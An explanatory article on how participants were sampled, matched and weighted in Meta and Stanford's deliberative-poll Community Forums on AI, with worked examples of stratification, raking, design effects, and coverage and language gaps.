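# Stratified random sampling in Meta's Community Forums on AI

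## The forums and the sampling ideas behind them

Meta's Community Forums on AI are public consultations on how chatbots, AI agents and AI glasses should work. Meta has held them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab since October 2023, and about 3,500 people from nine countries have taken part. Each forum is a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after the participants read balanced materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts.

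James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, began working on the method in the late 1980s. Bzdek (2026) writes in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that Fishkin wanted to improve on ordinary polling by having respondents deliberate in a structured and informed way. He ran the first deliberative poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, and in 2019 an event called America in One Room brought 523 Americans to Dallas to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. According to Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed Meta's 2023 forum, organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll about its own products.

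A few hundred participants can represent a country of millions only if the organisers choose them well. The standard method is stratified random sampling, which divides the population into groups (strata) and draws people at random within each, with known chances of selection. The forums used this method less directly than the word "representative" in their reports suggests. In 2023 the participants came from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and in the United States stratified random sampling was used to build the statistical target that the participants had to resemble.

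### The course of a forum

The 2023 forum, on AI chatbots, began with a baseline survey, conducted before anyone was invited to deliberate. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, roughly 4,000 in each country, and asked all of them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 5,476 expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which answered both surveys but did not deliberate. The control group makes it possible to distinguish changes of mind caused by the discussions from those that would have happened anyway. Meta provides forum participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare as needed.

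Before the event, participants received a 50-page information pack on how chatbots work and the topics they would discuss. The agenda consisted of 38 policy proposals, each with arguments for and against, and an advisory committee vetted the materials. Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford researchers chose the topics together. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of who ultimately has power in such a process.

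The discussions took place by video on 28 and 29 October 2023, in two sessions of about three hours. One session dealt with how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, the other with how they should interact with people. Both began in small groups of around eight to twelve; the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 groups and a group size of ten. The groups had no human moderator. Instead, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, software built by the lab and Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, introduced each topic, kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, nudged people who had not yet spoken and intervened when someone was uncivil.

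Participants in one room discussed a proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots as they like, even for romance. The first speaker had no objection. The second found the idea creepy, but on reflection added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution, and several hands went up. Discussion went less well in other rooms. Many participants did not realise that they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds, so groups sat in silence where a human moderator could have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing despite repeated nudges. These are one observer's impressions of a few rooms, so they do not show how common either kind of discussion was.

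Near the end of each discussion, the platform guided the group in writing questions for the experts. All the groups then joined a plenary session, where a panel of six AI specialists answered the questions the groups had voted for. The panels are meant to include competing views, so that participants hear the experts disagree with one another as well as correct the participants' errors.

After the weekend, the organisers invited all attendees and the whole control group to take the second survey. The final sample had 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group. Researchers compare each proposal's ratings before and after, but a deliberative poll can produce a result even if opinions don't change. Chang and colleagues stress that an opinion that is unchanged after a weekend of counter-arguments is as much a considered judgment as one that changes.

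The later forums followed the same process with small additions. In the 2025 wearables forum, participants could put questions beforehand to a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 56.5% of American participants used it, and the companion report on India puts the share there at 85.2% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

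### The four AI forums

The forerunner of Meta's AI forums was a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality worlds). It involved over 6,000 participants in 32 countries, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Meta has since held four forums on AI. The dates, questions and totals below come from Meta's own list.

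| Forum | Date | Countries | Question | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 forum | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide the way generative AI engages with users? | 1,545 |
| 2024 forum | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How should AI agents offer proactive, personalised experiences, and how should agents and users interact? | 887 |
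| Industry-wide forum | November 2025 | India, United States | How should people use AI agents, and where do users see the most value in them? | 503 |
| Wearables forum | November 2025 | India, United States | How do expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should decide the rules? | 550 (the two country reports add up to 580) |

Two of the forums concern AI agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf, whereas chatbots mainly answer questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that Meta joined with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft for the November 2025 forum on agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names several outside organizations that vetted the briefing materials, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, and announces a second industry-wide forum for 2026.

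Sources disagree on the number of participants in two of the forums. Democracy Technologies reports "over 800" people at the 2023 forum, while Stanford's breakdown by country totals 1,545, which is the better figure. For the wearables forum, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives 300 participants from the United States and 250 from India, while the lab's country reports give 319 and 261. The round numbers may be the intended sample sizes. The difference of 30 people doesn't affect the results, but anyone who quotes a total should cite its source.

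For every forum, the organisers recruited a separate sample in each country, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) recommends treating the 2024 forum as five independent deliberations. The forum's 887 participants therefore make up five samples averaging fewer than 200 people, each of which has to represent its own country.

### Populations, frames and samples

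Fishkin defends the deliberative poll as evidence of what the whole public would think if everybody had the time, information and arguments that the participants had. That inference depends on random selection, because people who select themselves tend to be keen and opinionated, and their considered views may differ from those other people would reach. Random selection also gives every citizen the same chance of being chosen, which is how he reconciles deliberation among a few hundred people with political equality among millions.

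The *population* is the set of people whom the results are supposed to describe. Accounts of the 2024 forum differ on what it was. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the participants as representative samples of the general population of five countries. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the same forum as a way to get feedback from Meta's users. These populations differ in any country where many people don't use Meta's services, and a sample that represents one will misrepresent the other.

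Researchers draw or match a sample using a *sampling frame*, a list or dataset that stands for the population. The frame can be an electoral roll, a file of postal addresses or a large government survey. People missing from the frame have no chance of being selected.

A *probability sample* is chosen at random, with every member of the frame having a known, nonzero chance of selection. In a simple random sample, the most basic kind, every possible set of 400 people is equally likely. Knowing the chances of selection lets the researcher correct for unequal ones afterwards and calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true value.

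A *stratified random sample* is a probability sample in which the researcher divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws people at random from each. Suppose 30% of a country's adults have a university degree and the frame records who they are. To fill 400 places, the researcher draws 120 people from the graduates and 280 from everyone else. This is proportionate stratification, because each stratum's share of the places matches its share of the population. To study graduates more closely, she could also draw extra graduates and give each of them less weight in the totals.

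A *quota sample* can end with the same 120 and 280. The researcher fixes the numbers in advance and lets interviewers or a website fill them with whoever is available and willing, turning graduates away once the 120 places are full. A table of demographics would look the same as for a stratified sample, even though the people in each group were not drawn at random. Graduates with free afternoons and an interest in technology, for example, may be overrepresented without the table showing it.

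An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, not a sampling design, and a person's chance of being in it is unknown. A polling firm can draw names from its panel at random, but this gives a probability sample of the panel, not of the public. It can also set quotas, or choose panel members who resemble a target sample drawn from a proper frame. YouGov did something close to the last of these for the 2023 forum.

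### What strata add to a sample of 400

The same country can illustrate the benefit of stratifying. Suppose that 70% of graduates support some proposal about AI, against 40% of everyone else. Support in the whole population is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, or 49%. A sample of 400 is realistic, since the four national samples in the 2023 forum ranged from 336 to 414.

Different random samples give slightly different answers, and the *standard error* measures how widely those answers scatter around the true value. For a proportion p and a simple random sample of n people from a large population, the formula is

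SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.49 × 0.51 / 400 ) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples will land within two standard errors of the truth, here between 44% and 54%.

For a proportionate stratified sample, p(1 − p) gives way to the average of the same quantity within the strata. With W for each stratum's share of the population,

SE = √( [W₁p₁(1 − p₁) + W₂p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

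= √( [0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6] / 400 ) = √( 0.231 / 400 ) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. Stratifying has bought a tenth of a point. A simple random sample would need about 433 people to do as well.

The gain is small because stratification removes only the variance that comes from the gap between graduates and non-graduates. That gap accounts for 0.0189 of the total variance of 0.2499 in the first formula, or under 8%. The other 0.231 comes from disagreement within each group, which stratification leaves unchanged. Stratification would remove far more if having a degree almost determined a person's opinion. With support of 90% among graduates and 10% among non-graduates, the standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 2.4.

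Opinions about AI products seldom divide neatly along demographic lines. In the American half of the wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found no statistically significant difference between men and women, or between age groups, in the average ratings of the proposals. A sample of 319 could miss a modest gap, but stratifying by sex or age would add little precision if the gap were modest.

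A simple random sample of 400 contains 120 graduates on average, but the number varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about nine, so a properly conducted draw can easily include 105 or 135. The stratified sample always contains 120. This certainty about composition is the main benefit of stratifying, and it is especially useful in a deliberative poll. An ordinary pollster who ends up with too few non-graduates can give each of them slightly more weight afterwards. In a forum, the discussion has by then taken place without the missing people, and weighting cannot add the arguments they would have made.

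Both formulas assume random selection and full participation. They measure only the variation due to chance, and don't account for some people being more likely to join a panel or attend a weekend of discussion. Suppose volunteers in both groups are five points more favourable to the proposal than other people with the same education. A sample of exactly 120 graduates and 280 others would then, on average, put support at 54% when it is really 49%. A sample ten times as large would still average 54%, with a standard error of only 0.8 points.

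## How the participants were selected and weighted

YouGov recruited all four national samples for the 2023 forum from its own opt-in panels. Chang and colleagues report that these panels have millions of members in many countries. Stanford's lab had worked with YouGov on more than a dozen projects since the late 2000s. The organisers wanted 200 participants in each country and got nearly twice as many. They also paid participants for their time. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of social influence in three events on Stanford's platform, reports that this is usual for events held there.

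Even a large panel of volunteers will not resemble a country's population by itself, so YouGov used matching and weighting to make its samples more representative. Chang and colleagues describe the procedure in detail only for the United States, which is also the only country for which they mention stratified sampling.

### The American procedure

YouGov built its target from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The bureau draws addresses at random, and the law requires the people who live there to answer. YouGov divided the full one-year sample for 2019 into strata, which Chang and colleagues do not list, and drew records at random within each. Every record in the public file has a weight, roughly the number of residents it represents, and records with higher weights were more likely to be drawn. YouGov drew with replacement, so the same record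 could be selected more than once.

The resulting file of anonymous records had about the same mix of people as the country and served as a model of a good random sample of Americans. YouGov could not have invited anyone in it, because the Census Bureau removes names and addresses before publishing the data.

Chang and colleagues call the American cases "matched" but don't describe how the matching was done. In the usual method, the researcher looks for the panel member closest to each record in the target file, and these members form the matched sample. For a record of a 52-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas with two years of college, the researcher would look for a panel member of about the same age, background, region and schooling. We don't know which characteristics YouGov matched on, how close the matches were, or whether it matched before or after the baseline survey. YouGov can't have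 used matching to make a final cut, because all 393 invited Americans who completed the second survey are in the final sample. By then, people's decisions about whether to give up a weekend had reduced the 4,082 respondents to those 393, so even a sample that matched the target perfectly at the start could have ended up matching it less well.

YouGov corrected the remaining differences with weights. A person with a weight of 2 counts twice in the totals, and a person with a weight of 0.5 counts half. YouGov calculated the American weights in three steps.

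YouGov began with *propensity scores*. It put the matched cases and the target records into one dataset and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which of the two sources each case came from:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ · age + b₂ · gender + b₃ · race + b₄ · education + b₅ · region

Here p is the probability that a case comes from the target file. (The formula is simplified, since race and region each need several terms.) People of a type that is common in the country but scarce among the matched cases get high scores. YouGov then divided the target file by score into ten equal parts, or deciles, and sorted the matched cases into the same ten bands. Each band should hold 10% of the matched cases. If the top band holds 5%, everyone in it gets a weight of 10/5 = 2. If another holds 16%, everyone in it gets 10/16, or about 0.63.

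The next step was *post-stratification*, which means dividing a finished sample into groups and weighting each group to match its share of the population. YouGov used every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. With two genders, that makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 cells, or about three people per cell for a sample of 393. Some of those cells must have been empty or nearly so, and weighting cannot correct for an empty cell. Pollsters normally merge small cells. Chang and colleagues do not say whether YouGov did this, or whether it calculated these weights on a larger sample.

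Finally, YouGov raked the weights on gender, age, education and race. It weighted the participants and the control group separately in all four countries.

### Raking on a small table

Raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until the sample matches the population on all of them. Suppose a sample of 100 people contains 40 graduates and 55 men, while the population is 30% graduates and 50% men. The researcher first weights graduates down and non-graduates up until education matches. The weighted sample is then 51.7% men, so she weights men down and women up. Gender now matches, but the share of graduates has fallen to 29.5%. She adjusts education again, then gender, and each correction is smaller than the last.

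| Group | People in sample | After correcting education | After correcting gender | Final count | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male graduates | 30 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 0.74 |
| Female graduates | 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| Male non-graduates | 25 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 1.12 |
| Female non-graduates | 35 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 1.20 |
| *Graduates, total* | 40 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 30.0 | |
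| *Men, total* | 55 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | |

The totals for gender and education now match the population, but the combinations of the two may not. If half of all graduates in the population are women, female graduates should make up 15% of the sample. Raking leaves them at 7.9% because it preserves the relationship between gender and education in the original sample, where male graduates outnumber female graduates three to one. Post-stratifying on combined cells avoids this problem if every cell contains people, which is presumably why YouGov did that first in the United States and then used raking to adjust the totals.

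### Brazil, Germany and Spain

Much less is on record about the other three countries. Chang and colleagues say that YouGov raked all four samples on the joint distribution of age and gender and, separately, on education. For example, a German sample weighted this way has the right share of women over 54 and the right share of people with each school certificate, but not necessarily the right share of women over 54 with each certificate. The American raking also included race. Nothing indicates that race or region was used in the other three countries.

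The targets for this raking came from "the sampling frames", but Chang and colleagues identify only the American one. They don't say whether YouGov used a census, a government survey or something else in Brazil, Germany and Spain, or whether it drew a random target sample there. They present the American procedure as an example, so the procedures in the other countries may have been similar.

For Germany, the organisers also had no data on education after secondary school. The figures give only participants' school certificates: 6.44% had the Hauptschule certificate (the lowest), 28.09% the Realschule certificate and 65.46% the Abitur, which qualifies its holders for university. If YouGov weighted German education on these certificates, it could not distinguish university graduates from people who went straight to work after the Abitur.

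### Where chance entered

The 2023 forum did not begin with a random draw of people, although Democracy Technologies describes a deliberative poll as beginning with a "random, representative sample of the population". To make a random draw, YouGov would have needed a list of American adults or addresses to stratify and draw from, and would then have had to persuade the people drawn to take part.

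America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, came much closer. It recruited its participants from AmeriSpeak, a panel run by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC draws addresses at random from a list that covers nearly all American households, and people cannot volunteer to join. It writes to and telephones the selected households, and sends interviewers to some that don't reply. The random selection makes AmeriSpeak a *probability panel*, in which each household's chance of selection is known.

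| Stage | 2023 forum, United States | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the panel | People sign up | NORC draws households at random and asks them to join |
| Setting a target | YouGov draws survey records at random within strata | Not needed to choose people |
| Choosing whom to survey | YouGov selects panel members; method not stated | NORC draws panel members at random |
| Agreeing to deliberate | Respondents decide | Respondents decide |
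| Forming a control group | Organisers divide the interested respondents; method not stated | NORC surveys a separate group from its panel |
| Attending | Invited people decide | Invited people decide |

The American selection therefore involved two random draws. The Census Bureau drew addresses, and YouGov drew records from the Bureau's file. Both draws helped determine the target. YouGov may also have sent its baseline survey to a random selection of panel members, but they would have been a random sample of the panel only. Chang and colleagues write that interested respondents "were assigned" to the invited group or the control group, but do not say whether the assignment was random. Random assignment would make the two groups easier to compare, but it would not make either more like the public. *Beyond Polarization* describes random assignment to discussion rooms as standard on Stanford's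 platform, but this happened after the participants had been chosen by other means.

Self-selection affected both events. Households that join AmeriSpeak have agreed to answer surveys, and people who fly to Dallas for a long weekend of political discussion are probably not typical of those invited. But NORC knows which addresses it drew, so it can compare those who took part with the original national sample and weight for the chances of selection. For the 2023 forum, participants can be compared only with those who took the baseline survey, because there is no list of the Americans who could have joined YouGov's panel but didn't.

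### The case for matching and the assumption behind it

Douglas Rivers, a Stanford political scientist who became YouGov's chief scientist, set out the case for matching in a 2007 paper, *Sampling for Web Surveys*. He reasoned that a very large panel will contain someone similar to almost any person in a random sample. A researcher can then draw the random sample without contacting anyone in it, which avoids refusals at that stage, and interview the similar panel members instead.

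If the matches are close, matching has an advantage over ordinary quotas: because it starts from individual people, it reproduces combinations of characteristics as well as totals. Quotas for women and for people without a degree can both be full even if hardly any of the women lack a degree.

Defenders of opt-in panels can also point out that most people whom a pollster selects at random do not answer, so the pollster has to weight those who do, on the assumption that they resemble the people in their group who didn't. On this view, both kinds of survey depend on a model of who takes part, and a well-matched volunteer sample may do better than a random sample with a very low response rate. This is a serious argument, but the two are not equivalent. Refusals can bias both, but an opt-in panel also starts with an unknown amount of selection bias, while a probability sample starts with none.

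The assumption that matching needs is that within each matched group, people who join think like people who don't. For an opinion Y and a group of people with the same characteristics x, statisticians write it as

E( Y | x, joined ) = E( Y | x )

The condition is that people of type x who join have the same average opinion as everyone of type x. If it fails, weighting can't correct the error. It failed in the earlier example, where volunteers were five points more favourable than other people with the same education, so a sample with exactly the right number of graduates still gave the wrong answer.

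The assumption is more plausible for some subjects than for others. People who answer online surveys for money may have much the same views on, say, hospital funding as their neighbours. It is harder to be confident about views on chatbots, because people who enjoy doing things online are more likely to join an online panel and to accept a weekend of video discussion, and are probably more likely to use AI. In the baseline survey, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. None of YouGov's listed weighting variables measures technology use.

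Having too many users in the sample would matter little where users and non-users agree. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups' views were generally similar across the four countries. In the United States, though, users were about 20 percentage points more favourable to humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If the share of users in the American sample was 20 points too high, measured support for these proposals before the discussions would be 4 to 6 points too high. Outside data would be needed to check whether the sample had too many users.

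A deliberative poll also needs a stronger version of this assumption than an ordinary survey does. The organisers want to know what the public would think after deliberating, so the joiners must resemble the non-joiners both in their initial opinions and in how they respond to arguments. Someone who likes talking to strangers about policy may change their mind more readily than someone of the same age and education who dreads it. Nobody can check directly whether the two groups respond alike, because the non-joiners never deliberate.

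Chang and colleagues write that their results are weighted and "therefore" generalisable to the population of each country. That conclusion also requires the assumption about joiners, which their methods section does not discuss.

### The cost of weighting in Brazil

Even when the assumption holds, a sample in which some people count much more than others gives less precise results than one of the same size in which everyone counts equally. The effect is clearest in Brazil, because so few participants there had little schooling.

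Chang and colleagues give two sets of education figures for the 336 Brazilian participants. The share with primary education or less is 7.74% in the summary of participants and 21.7% in a later comparison with the control group. Presumably the first set is unweighted and the second weighted. The numbers of people and the weights below are calculated from these two sets.

| Highest education | People | Share in the summary | Share in the later table | Implied weight |
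|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary or less | 26 | 7.74% | 21.7% | 2.80 |
| Secondary | 159 | 47.32% | 42.2% | 0.89 |
| Post-secondary, not university | 74 | 22.02% | 17.6% | 0.80 |
| Some university or higher | 77 | 22.92% | 18.5% | 0.81 |

The summary is certainly unweighted, since its percentages are exactly what 26, 159, 74 and 77 people out of 336 would give. The later table isn't labelled as weighted or unweighted, but Chang and colleagues say that the results in their report are weighted, and the American figures are consistent with that. The share of American participants with at least some university education falls from 68.45% in the summary to 62.3% in the later table, almost the same as the control group's 62.2%, as we would expect if both groups were raked to the same target.

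The Brazilian groups differ in education, which is a reason for some caution. In the later table, only 13.2% of the control group had primary education or less, against 21.7% of the participants, and merging the two lowest levels still leaves a gap of about three points. YouGov may have capped the weights or raked on other categories, or the table may contain an error. I still read the table as weighted, because nothing else easily explains the rise from 7.74% to 21.7%.

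The usual measure of the cost is the *design effect*, the factor by which a design increases the variance of a result compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For weighting, the statistician Leslie Kish gave a convenient approximation:

design effect = n · Σw² / (Σw)²

where w is each person's weight and n the number of people. If all the weights are equal, the result is 1. When everyone in a group has the same weight, the formula reduces to squaring each group's weighted share, dividing by its unweighted share and adding up the results. For Brazil that gives

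0.217²/0.0774 + 0.422²/0.4732 + 0.176²/0.2202 + 0.185²/0.2292 ≈ 1.27

Dividing 336 by the unrounded figure gives an *effective sample size* of about 264. Considering education alone, the 336 Brazilians provide about as much information as 264 equally weighted people. For a proposal with 50% support, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 3.1 points. These figures are calculated from the published percentages because the methods section gives no design effects. For the United States, the same calculation gives a design effect of only 1.02, equivalent to losing eight people out of 393.

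Nearly all of the Brazilian loss comes from the 26 people with the least schooling, who make up more than a fifth of the weighted result. If five of them switch from opposing a proposal to supporting it, the national figure rises by about 4 points, compared with 1.5 points for five average participants in an unweighted sample. The true design effect is probably somewhat higher than 1.27, because YouGov also weighted on age and gender. It could be lower for questions where education largely determines the answer, since Kish's approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to opinion.

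YouGov was still right to weight the sample. If support for a proposal were 20 points higher among Brazilians with little schooling than among everyone else, the unweighted result would be nearly 3 points too low, and a larger sample with the same makeup would not fix this. Removing an error of that size is usually worth a slightly larger random error.

Weighting could not bring more Brazilians whose education ended at primary school into the discussions, however. The 26 who took part averaged fewer than one per room of ten. With 21.7% of the places, there would have been about two per room. Many Brazilian groups must therefore have discussed chatbots without hearing from any of them.

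### Recruitment in the 2024 and 2025 forums

Much less information is available about recruitment for the later forums. The published summaries of the 2024 forum do not name a recruiter, a panel, a quota or a weighting method. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's April 2025 results page gives the size of the control group, 1,033 people, but does not explain how either they or the participants were recruited. The lab's later summary of the research adds that the participants were "representative with respect to gender" and varied in age, education and whether they lived in a city. Almost any group of 887 people would vary in these ways, so this is a much weaker claim than representativeness. Meta describes the 887 participants as a "representative sample" without explaining how the sample was drawn.

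YouGov's role in 2023 is not evidence that it recruited participants in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 forums had no countries in common, and a firm with a large panel in Germany may have a small one or none in Nigeria.

The public accounts of the industry-wide forum also omit who recruited the participants and from what pool. Meta calls the 503 participants a representative sample, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab refers to "nationally representative samples" of the United States and India.

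The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has published a full report on each country in the wearables forum. The American report describes the participants as representative of the general population, and the Indian report uses nearly the same sentence. Neither report has a section on recruitment, names a polling firm, or mentions a sampling frame, quotas or weights. The reports also do not state whether the 580 participants came from an opt-in panel, a probability panel or somewhere else.

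The percentages suggest that the samples were weighted. The Indian report says 0.5% of its 261 participants were illiterate, but one person would be 0.4% and two would be 0.8%, so the figure isn't a simple count. Likewise, 4.3% of the 319 Americans had not finished high school, but 13 people would be 4.1% and 14 would be 4.4%. Missing answers could also produce such figures, but in the Indian case about 40 people or more would have had to skip the question.

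If the Indian figures are weighted, it is unclear what population they were weighted to match. They show 61.8% men and 17.6% rural residents, but men make up about half of India's adults, and most people there live in the countryside. Weights based on the national census would have corrected both figures. The target may have been India's internet users, or the weights may have left out gender and place of residence. The same doubt applies to education, since the participants had significantly more of it than the control group. Raking both groups to the same education target, as YouGov said it did in 2023, should have removed most of that difference.

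An appendix to the Indian report gives the share of women as 61.8%. The American appendix gives 49.3%, while the main table lists 50.9% women and 49.1% men. In both countries, the appendix figure for women is close or equal to the main table's figure for men, so the most likely explanation is that the lab mislabeled that row.

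## Countries, languages and people out of reach

Matching and weighting work only on people who can enter the sample in the first place. A survey has *coverage error* when part of the population can't enter it, for example because they are offline or don't speak its language. The size of the error depends on how many people the survey misses and how much their opinions differ from everyone else's:

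coverage error = share missed × (average of people within reach − average of people out of reach)

Suppose 40% of a country's adults are offline, and a proposal has the support of 60% of people online and 45% of people offline. True support is 54%, but the average estimate from online samples would be 60%, an overestimate of 0.4 × (60 − 45) = 6 points. As with the bias from volunteering, neither a larger sample nor demographic weighting reliably removes this error.

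YouGov's American target file for the 2023 forum included people with no internet connection, but its online panel did not. The final sample could therefore include people who resembled offline Americans in age, race and schooling, but no one who was offline.

Offline people count as missing only if the results are meant to describe the general public, as Stanford's reports claim, rather than Meta's users.

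### Meta's choice of countries

Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. Chang and colleagues describe them as having a large number of Meta users, but don't say whether Meta chose them for that reason. For the 2024 forum, Meta wanted to extend public input beyond the Global North, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

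Sampling the world's population would require a random draw of countries, or of places within all countries, with more populous ones more likely to be selected. The researcher could then calculate how far the result might differ from the world average. That calculation is impossible when a company picks four or five countries for its own reasons, and the results give no information about countries it did not pick. For instance, none of the nine countries in the AI forums is in East Asia.

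Stanford's advice to treat each country as a separate deliberation is consistent with this limit, but the publicity is not. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the 2023 results as the views of "the global public", and Meta calls the 2024 findings a helpful perspective on "global attitudes". Both phrases are too broad for a set of separate national samples.

Pooled results also depend on how many people took part in each country. Spain had 414 participants in 2023 and the United States had 393, so a simple average across participants gives Spain slightly more weight, although the United States has about seven times as many people. Before the discussions, participants rated whether chatbots should use data such as a person's online activity to personalise their answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average ratings were 7.01 in Brazil, 5.74 in Spain, 5.18 in the United States and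 4.04 in Germany. The pooled average is 5.4, which looks like mild approval and hides opposition in Germany and strong support in Brazil.

Comparing pooled participants with a pooled control group can even create a difference that exists in no country. Brazilians made up 33% of the control group but only 22% of the participants. If each country's control group had given the same ratings as its participants, the pooled control average on this proposal would still have been 5.7, about a quarter of a point above the participants' average. *Beyond Polarization* appears to analyse the 2023 forum as one dataset of 1,529 people, so differences between countries may affect its results. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares the effects of chatbots and deliberative polls on people's opinions, avoids the problem by using only the 393 Americans.

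### People offline

The 2023 forum could not reach offline people in any of its four countries, but their absence probably matters more in the countries of the later forums. DataReportal, which compiles statistics on internet use, estimated that about 52% of India's population and 46% of Nigeria's were online at the start of 2024. Both figures count children, so the shares among adults are higher, but hundreds of millions of people were still offline.

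Internet access is also unequal within countries. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 57% of men aged 15 to 49 had ever used the internet, compared with 33% of women. More people have gone online since then, but a similar gap would help explain the surplus of men in the Indian sample for the wearables forum. That sample also had few rural participants and hardly any who were illiterate. In the 2011 census, the latest with published results, 69% of Indians lived in rural areas and 26% of those aged seven and over could not read and write. Literacy has improved since 2011, but not by enough to explain the difference.

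The 2024 samples are harder to judge because nobody has published how the organisers recruited them. Recruiters might have approached people in person and lent them equipment. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that large majorities of participants had used AI before the forum, including nearly 70% in Turkey, so most already had internet access.

Meta's offer of devices and connections can help people who are invited but have a poor connection, but not those whom no recruiter contacts. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe other barriers on Stanford's platform. Some people are not comfortable with computers, some have impairments that the interface does not accommodate, and others have no quiet room at home. Everyone in a group must also be free at the same hour. Online events make attendance easier for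 people who can't travel, such as carers, so moving a deliberation online changes both who is left out and how many.

Connection problems depend partly on a forum's design. Gelauff and colleagues mention an audio-only trial in Nepal that used the same platform, and its results mostly agreed with those of in-person discussion. Audio works on a much weaker connection than the video used in Meta's forums, but it still requires one.

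### Which language served which country

In 2023, participants in each country deliberated in its main language. For 2024, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists four languages for five countries without saying which was used in which country, though most of the matches are easy to infer. Gelauff and colleagues list English and Hindi for both 2025 forums.

| Country | Forum | Language | Basis |
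|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2023 | Portuguese | Stated |
| Germany | 2023 | German | Stated |
| Spain | 2023 | Spanish | Stated |
| United States | 2023 and 2025 | English | Stated for 2023, inferred for 2025 |
| Turkey | 2024 | Turkish | Inferred |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 | Arabic | Inferred |
| Nigeria | 2024 | English | Inferred |
| South Africa | 2024 | English | Inferred |
| India | 2024 and 2025 | Hindi, possibly also English | Inferred |

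The uncertainty about India matters because many Indians do not speak Hindi. The 2011 census recorded Hindi as the mother tongue of about 44% of Indians, including speakers of Bhojpuri and several other languages that it counts under Hindi. Counting second and third languages as well, about 57% knew Hindi and about 11% knew English.

If the Indian forums used only Hindi, they excluded about 43% of the population. If they also used English, they excluded at least 32%, and probably more, since many English speakers also know Hindi. The exclusion varies heavily by region because Hindi is much less common in southern and eastern states, so a sample could match India on age, gender and education and still contain very few people from Tamil Nadu.

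Adding English would bring in some of these people, but mainly the better educated. It would also divide the discussion, because each room on the platform uses one language. A Hindi speaker from a small town and an English speaker from Chennai could both be in the Indian sample without hearing each other's arguments.

Nigeria has no comparable census figures for English. English is the official language and the language of most schooling, but Nigerians speak more than 500 languages, and Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo each have tens of millions of speakers. A forum in English is therefore most likely to miss Nigerians who had little schooling. In South Africa's 2022 census, under 9% of people mainly spoke English at home, although many more know it. In Saudi Arabia's census the same year, foreigners made up about 42% of the population, and many of them come from countries where Arabic is not the main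 language.

Language also limited the 2023 forum's reach. In the 2019 American Community Survey, which YouGov used to build its target, about 8% of the US population aged five and over spoke English less than "very well". Many of them mainly speak Spanish. The organisers had Spanish-language materials and rooms that weekend, but only for participants in Spain.

The 2022 metaverse forum ran on the same platform in 19 languages, so the software did not impose these limits. However, each extra language requires more translation, more staff who speak it and enough participants to fill its rooms.

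### What had to be translated

Besides the survey, a forum needs translations of the briefing pack and videos, the arguments shown on screen, the platform's recorded instructions and prompts, and the experts' answers. Researchers who don't speak the language also need the transcripts translated.

In the software that Gelauff and colleagues describe, an organiser prepares a separate agenda for each language and assigns it to a set of rooms. Each language also has up to 20 texts for prompting quiet participants. Some contain a blank that the software fills with the person's name, and others have one for the argument that the group has discussed least. The minimum length of a question to the experts also varies by language.

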